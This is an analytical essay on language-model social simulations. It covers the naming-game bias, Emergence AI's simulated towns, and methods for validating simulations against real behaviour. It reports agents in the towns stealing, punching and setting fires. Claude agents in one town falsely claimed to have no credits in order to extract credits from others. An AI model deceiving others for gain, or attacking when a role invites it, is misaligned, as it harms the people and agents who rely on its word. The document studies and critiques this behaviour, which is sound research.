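Groups can also develop a preference that none of their members showed alone. In a 2025 study of conventions among language models, Ashery and colleagues had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name, such as a letter of the alphabet, from a shared list. They earned points if they picked the same name and lost points if they did not. Agents saw only their own recent rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger group.

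The groups settled on a common name without any leader. They also settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents with no history had shown no preference among them. A small number of agents committed to another name could sometimes overturn the convention.

Such a bias can come from how agents respond to a mismatch. As an illustration, suppose that a group of 24 is evenly split between the names A and B. Whenever two agents disagree, one of them switches, and the switch goes to A 55% of the time. Only these meetings change the count, so the chance that A takes over the whole group is

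1 / (1 + (0.45 / 0.55)^12) = 92%

The vote on each move in the million-step puzzle follows this same formula, with a lead of 12. In a group of 200, the exponent is 100, so a lean of five percentage points toward A makes A almost certain to win. Adding more agents makes that outcome even more likely. A researcher who checked only each agent's first choice before the simulation would not detect the problem.

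### Five copies of one town

The company Emergence AI tested how the choice of model affects a society in which agents can starve. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each powered all ten agents in one town. In the fifth, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The runs were to last 15 days.

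Every town had the same ten roles, from conflict mediator to resource strategist. The towns had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain locations. Agents kept a record of events, a diary and a list of their relationships, and they could read real news.

Each agent lost energy constantly and was told in its prompt that it would die if its energy reached zero. To recharge, an agent had to go home and spend credits. Each agent began with three credits and could win more in a regular contest, where agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved the new credits. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. Euronews (2026) notes that an agent could also die by a vote of the others.

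The residents could change their own laws. A proposal passed when 70% of all agents supported it, counting the proposer, and the program then carried it out. The table shows the survival and crime figures the company reported, and the voting figures that Tyl (2026) copied from the company's chart for *Five Worlds, Five Fates*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes | Votes in favour |
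|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 332 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 161 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 178 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 35 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same, but they publish numbers for only one run per town and don't say how many runs they did. If they ran the GPT-5-mini town three times and it died out every time, the true chance of extinction could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three runs would end in extinction about 5% of the time.

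The models also differed in size. Akkil and colleagues chose "fast", "flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and they warn against ranking the companies by the results. Claude Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest model, so the comparison may have favoured Claude. Grok ran without a reasoning mode.

### Crime and survival

Crime is a plausible explanation for the destruction of the Grok town. The events of its first evening resemble Granovetter's crowd, in that an agent that hits only those who have hit it stays peaceful until another agent starts. At 18:25 Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back within the minute. At 19:38 Flora stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the day, five of the ten agents had broken the rules.

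The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, yet none of its agents died. Tech Monitor counts 111 acts of arson and 507 physical conflicts, which leaves 65 crimes that were presumably thefts. A punch could not kill directly, and a fire closed a building for four hours. Theft was more dangerous than a punch because it took credits the victim needed to recharge. Gemini's agents also gave each other an average of 1.4 credits per agent per day, which may have kept poorer agents alive. The paper does not give the cause of each death in the Grok town, so it remains a guess that crime led to its extinction.

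The set-up encouraged some of the violence. Every prompt listed punching as a way to regain influence, which was one of four needs that an agent had to satisfy. The prompts also stated that violence was criminal. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the suggested methods included physical confrontations. Blackbox's role was to take what it could. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas.

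Every town had the same prompts and tools, so these cannot explain why Claude's agents committed no crimes and Gemini's committed 683. But because the prompts and tools suggested attacks, the totals are a poor estimate of how often these models would attack anyone without that suggestion. A crime here may also involve no error of reasoning, because the agent may have been competently playing an aggressive role.

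### How ten peaceful agents died

The GPT-5-mini town is the clearest case of failure without aggression, but accounts of it disagree. Huxiu calls it a "meeting society" that talked until it starved, and Tyl writes that the residents spent the whole week in meetings and drafted social contracts. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reports only that they forgot to prioritise their survival. This is closer to Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, which says the residents failed to take actions related to survival and does not mention endless meetings.

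According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents "act but do not coordinate". The published measurements fit this description better than they fit a week of debate. The town produced two proposals and 12 public posts, but no votes and no new constitutional articles. Its agents declared about one of 90 possible relationships. Only 24% of the buildings had three or more visitors, and only 21% of the ordinary tools had three or more users.

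Early death does not explain such low numbers, because Grok's agents died sooner and still made ten proposals, cast 35 votes, and reached 65% of the buildings and 56% of the tools by the same measure.

These figures leave out private conversation, so the residents may still have talked a great deal. The logs of their actions would show whether they did. The paper announces the release of the logs, but in June 2026 the project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, still listed the data on individual tool calls as coming soon. The daily counts in the paper show only that the town's activity ended on 4 April, the seventh date in the record.

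The paper classifies the town as "dysfunction without governance", a category it defines as having an intact population, even though all ten agents were dead. By the paper's own definitions, both this town and the mixed one collapsed, because each lost more than half its agents before the end.

Calling the extinction a knowing–doing gap would require evidence that the agents had worked out what to do and then failed to do it. The prompt stated that an agent without energy would die, but that doesn't show that the agents had worked out how to avoid it. The logs could distinguish several cases. An agent that died with unspent credits failed to recharge. One that died with none may never have entered the grant contest, or may have entered and received no votes.

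If nobody voted in the contest, the failure was collective. Ten agents with three credits each have 30 in total and receive no more without grants, so an agent could recharge on time, share fairly and still die with the others.

Using one model for every agent also raises the risk that they all fail at once, just as agents that share a model tend to accept a false claim together.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a later test of groups that share a limited resource, reports a similar collapse. In one condition, every group run by GPT-5.4 Mini lasted exactly seven rounds and left no survivors. Their members were almost equal, with a Gini coefficient of 2% (0 means complete equality). In another condition, the coefficient was 21% and an average of 1.4 members survived. The conditions also differed in other ways, so inequality may not explain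 the survival. But the first result shows how similarly copies of one model can behave, even as their groups collapse.

### What 98% approval can hide

Claude's town may have had the opposite problem, since its agents approved almost every proposal. On the first day they passed a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. Emergence AI suspects the agents were approving proposals without scrutiny. On its scale, any approval rate above 85% is a sign of this.

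Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* reports that Claude's town passed 98% of its proposals, but that figure is the share of votes in favour, about 325 of 332. The difference matters because the proposer counted as one supporter and a proposal passed automatically with six more votes. The town cast an average of only 5.7 votes per proposal, so several agents usually did not vote.

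Stopping a vote early can raise the share of votes in favour, unless agents vote in a random order. Supporters may well vote first, especially if the proposer has just asked them to. If seven of ten agents support a law and vote first, and voting then stops, the record shows 100% approval even though three agents oppose the law. The 98% is therefore compatible with considerable unrecorded opposition.

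The agents who did vote may have agreed out of conformity, or they may have agreed sincerely, since ten copies of one model may reach the same view of a proposal independently. The prompt told them to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by having each agent vote privately before any of them sees the others' votes.

Either way, the 70% rule protects such a town less than it seems to. Suppose each of the other nine agents has a 30% chance of missing the harm in a proposal. The proposal gets the six votes it needs from them 2.5% of the time if they judge independently, but 30% of the time if they all judge alike.

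The agents in Claude's town got along in the town hall, but some lied about money. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the record of credits and confirmed 18 in this town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits to spend said that it had none, would soon shut down and needed one. The 18 messages came from only a few episodes, since one claim sent to five agents counts five times. These agents understood their situation and lied about it, so better reasoning would not have prevented the lies. In a poorer town, such lies could lead to deaths, because agents who cannot tell a false plea from a real one may stop answering both.

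### A Claude agent among arsonists

Claude, which had previously committed no violations, committed some in the mixed town. Emergence AI concluded that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, and Tyl compares Claude to a good child in bad company. The table gives each model's violations as a share of its actions.

| Model | Alone in a town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
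| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Claude's 0.04% violation rate comes from three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade, a Claude agent, committed all three on the tenth day, when it threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, and then stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice. Retaliation explains Kade's behavior at least as well as learning from badly behaved agents does. Kade never lost a home in the all-Claude town, so nobody knows whether it would have behaved differently there after the same provocation.

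There are also too few violations to establish a change. Kade committed three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in Claude's own town. At the mixed town's rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, and none about 26% of the time.

Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's larger improvement to the restraint of a peaceful majority. But elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the majority as violators when they praise the two Claude agents for continuing their research. The individual counts support the idea of a peaceful majority, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. Grok's agents may have picked up peaceful norms. They may also have had fewer neighbours who hit back, which would stop the chains of retaliation that filled the first evening in their own town. Only three of the ten roles ran on Grok here,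 so the comparison can't separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the roles.

The total of 237 comes from the paper's breakdown by agent, but the company's chart shows 352 crimes for the same town. The paper also gives Flora 28 acts of arson in one place and 56 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the ranking of the towns, but they make small differences in the rates hard to trust.

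Crime in the mixed town levelled off around 8 April. By then, seven residents had died, according to the company's post. Their deaths are a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that the residents may have developed some restraint.

The three survivors, who included both Claude agents, then spent several days preparing for the arrival of an agent called Lux. They worked on a welcome protocol, rules for preserving the town's history and a public letter to Lux. They had proposed creating this agent, and the system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. This resembles the search for the invented mailing list in the AI Village, except that the residents had an official record that their proposal had gone through. The paper nevertheless counts a claim about Lux as misinformation. The town hall administrator, a language model that carried out the laws behind the scenes,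 may have made the first error.

### Blocking crimes does not keep agents alive

Emergence AI recommends that a program outside the model check every action before carrying it out and refuse any that breaks a rule, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Such a program would have saved Kade's home by refusing to light fires. The towns already had a weak version of this safeguard, since an agent could not vote without going to the town hall. Gizmodo points out that Emergence AI sells the kind of verified safety system it recommends. The company also built the towns, chose the tools and named the outcomes, which is a reason to want the experiment repeated independently, though the argument for such checks does not depend on the experiment.

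Preventing crimes would not have saved the GPT-5-mini town, where the agents committed only two and died because of what they failed to do. Replacing some of the ten copies with other models would make their failures less alike, but the only mixed town lost seven of its ten agents. The harness could send each agent home to recharge whenever its energy ran low. That would have helped only while the credits lasted, because new ones came from a contest in which the agents had to take part and vote.

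## Testing whether a simulation tells us about people

Emergence AI's agents argued about laws and pleaded for credits in fluent English, but there was no real town to compare them with. If a simulation is supposed to reveal something about people, researchers have to validate it by checking its results against evidence about real people that they did not use to build it.

Many researchers have checked instead whether the simulated people are believable, as the judges of Smallville's interviews did. Believability is weak evidence of accuracy, because language models write believable text whether or not the behaviour it describes is accurate. Suppose judges would find 95% of accurate simulations believable, and 90% of inaccurate ones. If a simulation has a 50% chance of being accurate before it is judged, finding it believable raises that chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.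 Judges also miss differences that a program can measure. Simulated conversations tend to be longer, politer and more articulate than real ones, according to a review by Larooij and Törnberg (2025), *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

### Four separate checks

Take a simulation of a town during a flood. Researchers can compare it with a real flood in four ways.

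| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Individual choices | Does a simulated resident leave if the real one did? |
| Distribution across people | Are there as many early leavers and as many who refuse to go? |
| Process of interaction | Do residents leave for the same reasons, such as a neighbour's departure? |
| Group outcome | Do as many people leave in total? |

A simulation can reproduce a group outcome for the wrong reason. In many real social networks, a few people have many friends and most have few. One explanation is that newcomers prefer people who are already popular. In a 2023 experiment, language-model agents joined a network one at a time and chose friends from a list of names and friend counts. The network developed the expected pattern, but only when the experimenters kept changing the names. A broad spread of popularity also appeared when the list showed only names. The agents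 could not see who was popular in that case, so the spread presumably came from the model's bias toward certain names.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical audit of such simulations, adds a version in which the agents talked to each other and never saw a friend count. The resulting pattern was statistically indistinguishable from the original, although with 300 agents the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The distinction matters to a social media company that wants to predict the effect of hiding follower counts. Hiding them should spread attention more evenly if users follow whoever is already popular, but should change nothing if users choose by name.

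### How 35 studies validated their simulations

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched for studies in which several language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour, and found 35. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, and 22 used them as their main evidence. The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), crowdworkers or other language models.

About half of the 35 studies made some objective comparison, for example with real posts on Twitter or Reddit. That is an improvement on many older agent-based models, but the comparison often had little to do with the research question. Researchers studying how a ranking algorithm affects what people share learn little from finding that their simulated posts are worded like real ones. One person classified all the studies, so some borderline cases are uncertain.

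Most of the studies reported only one run, and cost is a likely reason. A simulation with 100 agents, ten interactions per step and 100 steps makes 100,000 calls to the model. At the prices of June 2025, a run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the larger sum as half a million, apparently a slip.)

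Agent-based models were hard to validate long before language models. Programmers often chose the rules by intuition, and with enough adjustable rules a model can produce almost any pattern. Other researchers could rarely replicate the results, and some came from software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make these problems worse. A language model is opaque and inconsistent from run to run, and it may reproduce a stereotype of a group or repeat a published finding.

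Researchers could trust an older model either because it matched detailed data or because it was so simple that a reader could follow every step, like Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of how individual preferences about neighbours can divide a city. A simulation built on a language model is too opaque to follow in this way, and few researchers have tested one well enough against data. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such simulations currently seem able to contribute neither theory nor empirical findings. This is too harsh as a general verdict, because researchers can test a simulation's predictions on new data without understanding the model inside it. Larooij and Törnberg also recommend showing that simulations work in limited settings.

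### What agents see and when they act

Even agents that choose as people do can produce the wrong outcome if the simulated town works differently from a real one. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that developers optimise agents to stay in character and sound plausible, whereas a simulation needs agents whose decisions respond correctly to incentives and limits. For example, a model playing a shopkeeper might complain convincingly about a new tax but leave its prices unchanged.

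Li and Tao also object to treating a society as a conversation, because what people do depends on what they find out, when they can act and what they give up by acting. They propose specifying these things in every simulation. At each step, one rule determines what each agent sees and another selects who acts. The selected agents choose their actions, and the program then updates the agents' memories and surroundings.

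The order in which agents act can by itself change the result. Suppose that five residents will leave a flooded street once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have left, respectively. If the program asks them in that order, all five leave in the first round. If it asks them in the reverse order, only one leaves per round. With one round per hour and water arriving after three hours, everyone escapes in the first version and two people are trapped in the second.

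The information agents start with also matters. If every prompt contains the flood warning, the whole town learns of the flood at the same moment, though some real residents would be asleep. Such a simulation cannot test a better warning system, because it assumes the warning reaches everyone immediately.

Critics worry that writing out these rules brings back the rigidity of the older models. Li and Tao reply that leaving them out only moves the assumptions into the prompts and the code, where they are harder to find. For example, the program has to prompt the five residents in some order, even if nobody chose it deliberately. But Li and Tao's work is a position paper with no experiments, so it is unclear how often such choices have changed published results.

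### Variety, drift and wording

Some questions require more variety among agents than others. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a study could still answer its question if every agent behaved like the average person. A study of which way average opinion moves might still work, but a study of whether a riot starts would not, as Granovetter's crowd shows.

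Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings. All of them checked the average, but only nine checked the spread. Seven of those nine found less variation than among people, and none demonstrated a match. When the average is right but the spread is too small, they advise researchers to claim only broad patterns, such as the direction of a change, and not exact shares or the path of any one agent.

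Agents may also change over a long run for no social reason. A small difference in the prompt can make a cautious resident bold. If the neighbours follow, a researcher might mistake this drift for a shift in public opinion. The researcher can check for this drift by running each resident without news or neighbours and seeing whether the answers still change.

Wording can matter as much as context. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether agents carry out the intended meaning of their instructions by using a rule whose correct result a program can calculate. In this model of opinions, each person holds a view between −1 and 1 and adopts the average view of those contacts who are not too far away:

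new view = average of contacts' views that lie within ε of one's own

With ε = 0.9, a person at 0.2 whose contacts are at 0.6, 1.0 and −0.9 ignores the last one and moves to 0.8, the average of the other two. The experiment turned such numbers into statements about free markets and planned economies. Each agent, run on Llama 2, read its contacts' posts and wrote an updated opinion, which Llama 2 then converted back into a number.

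When all 20 agents could read each other's posts, the result was on the wrong side of the debate in 11.8% of updates. Ju and colleagues then reworded one question in the last step. The original version asked whether a post supported one side and assumed it supported the other if not, while the new version named both sides. The error rate rose to 44.0%. This was the most extreme case. In three sparser networks, the error rate rose from 9–16% to 18–26%.

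The altered question was only used to measure the agents' opinions, so the agents may have followed their instructions equally well both times, but a researcher would still have drawn the wrong conclusion. Newer models may be more consistent than Llama 2. Even if agents matched the formula perfectly, that would show only that they follow it, and the formula may describe people badly.

### Results the model has already read

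A simulation can also match people because the model was trained on descriptions of their behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to the naming game, in which groups of agents settled on a common name without a leader. The model may have learned from published accounts that groups in this game reach agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, accept that contamination is an important problem but deny that it explains their main results. It does seem unlikely to explain one of them, that groups favoured a particular letter as the name even when their members showed no preference on their own, because accounts of the game would hardly have taught the model to do this.

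Changing the wording of a known experiment is not enough to prevent leakage. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found leakage of 1 to 45% in popular question-answering tests, and notes that paraphrased and translated copies can escape the usual filters. Models can also identify a historical event after a researcher has removed the names. Comparison with well-known social patterns is the form of validation most exposed to leakage, and it was a main technique in 14 of the 35 studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed.

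Unpublished data, or data that people produced after the model's training ended, are much safer. *The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which should have no information about later experiments. Such a model would probably also imitate people of the past, which limits its use for today's policies.

### Models that recognise the experiment

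A model that has never seen a study's results may still guess what the researcher hopes to find. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 studies from 350 papers. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, had to infer from the studies' instructions what each simulation was about. They were right 65.2% of the time overall, and about 95% of the time for bargaining experiments such as the ultimatum game. Older models were right 50.8% of the time in a pilot that covered only 39 papers, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

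The researchers then repeated an experiment on Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, which predicts, for example, that two friends will come to share their enemies. The original prompts stated who liked whom, and 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced. The agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. When the agents instead had varied profiles and had to work out the relationships from conversation, the balanced share fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who disliked each other usually kept both. Adding only conversation had made almost no difference. Still, some of the fall may come from the harder task, since an agent that misjudges who is friends with whom cannot restore the balance even if it tries.

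Other prompts directly instruct agents to produce the result. In a simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

We can't tell from these repetitions how many of the 576 studies would fail, because the researchers chose to repeat experiments that broke their rules. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing a participant. Human participants also guess the purpose of experiments. In a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, the effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis. But an experimenter can recruit people who have never heard of Heider, whereas every copy of a model has learned from the same textbooks.

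### Simulations as pilot studies

Jacy Anthis and colleagues defend simulations in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept that simulated people are too uniform, misrepresent some groups and tend to give answers that please the user. Simulated people may also reach the same answers as humans through different processes, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. The researchers think all of these problems can be addressed. For example, to reduce the tendency to please, a researcher can ask the model to predict as an expert what a participant would do, instead of asking it to play the participant.

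Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations today for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding promising ideas can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Suppose a health agency has 40 draft messages, of which four would work. It uses a simulation to pick ten, including three of the four. Testing those ten on real people costs a quarter as much as testing all 40 and still finds three good messages. Ten messages picked at random would contain one on average. The simulation's mistakes do limited harm because the agency still tests the selected messages on real people, though it will never learn that one of the messages it discarded would have worked.

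The critics accept much of this. Larooij and Törnberg see a role for simulations in the early stages of theorising, and Wu and colleagues want to use them to generate hypotheses. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon simulated data could replace human data. Anthis and colleagues hope that wider use will soon be possible as models improve, but larger models are not better at predicting every kind of human choice.

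### Forecasting events

AI systems already forecast real events about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

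Predicting an event does not require reproducing anyone's behaviour. For example, a forecaster can combine polls with the results of earlier votes to estimate a 70% chance that a town will vote to close its market street. Forecasts are scored on accuracy, so a good forecaster should avoid the human mistakes that a model standing in for people has to reproduce.

A forecast may also be reliable only while conditions stay the same. If 60% of residents left in each of the last three floods, 60% is a sensible forecast for the next one. But we can't tell from that record how residents would respond to a new kind of warning. Researchers who simulate people can still follow the practice of forecasting contests and make their predictions before the answer exists, so that no model can have read it.

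### Testing a new flood warning

Suppose a town wants to add a line to its flood warnings telling residents how many households on their street have already left. The town has 40 streets with 25 households each. After last year's flood, it asked every household when they left and what they had seen and heard, but it never published the answers. The town could test a simulation of the new warning as follows.

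1. Before the first run, the town writes down what it wants to know (how many more households leave within six hours), how large an effect would justify the change (10 percentage points) and which results would count against the simulation.

2. It uses 20 streets to build the simulation and holds back the other 20. It divides the data by street because a household's answers also reveal what its neighbours did.

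3. It asks several models what the prompts are testing and rewrites them if half or more guess correctly. It also deletes any sentence that tells residents how to react to their neighbours.

4. It simulates last year's flood on the held-back streets, with the old warning, and makes all four comparisons. The simulation should predict who left better than a guess that everyone did what the majority did. It should contain the right shares of people who left in the first hour and people who never left. It should also match the total for each hour. To check the process, the town hides the neighbours' departures from the simulated residents. They should then leave later, by about as much as real households whose neighbours were away that week.

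5. It simulates the old and new warnings with five wordings of the prompts, three models and two orders of acting, ten times each. That makes 600 runs, or $3,000 to $60,000 at the 2025 prices for 100 agents. If the warning helps with some wordings and does harm with others, the town stops here.

6. It fits a simple threshold model to the same 20 streets. If that model predicts the held-back streets equally well, the town has no reason to pay for the language model.

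7. It seals the simulation's prediction and holds a drill in which 20 randomly chosen streets receive the new warning and 20 the old one.

The drill is less precise than a test of 1,000 independent households, because neighbours influence each other. If the correlation within a street is 0.05, the sample is equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.05), or about 455 independent households. With about 60% leaving, the margin of error for the difference between the two warnings is roughly 9 percentage points. If the simulation predicted a gain of 15 points, a gain of 2 in the drill would contradict it. A gain of 12 would be consistent with the prediction, but people in a drill are not afraid, so the town should compare again after the next real flood. It could then reasonably use the simulation to choose between similar wordings of the warning. A compulsory evacuation would need a new test, because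 residents would be responding to the threat of a fine as well as to their neighbours.
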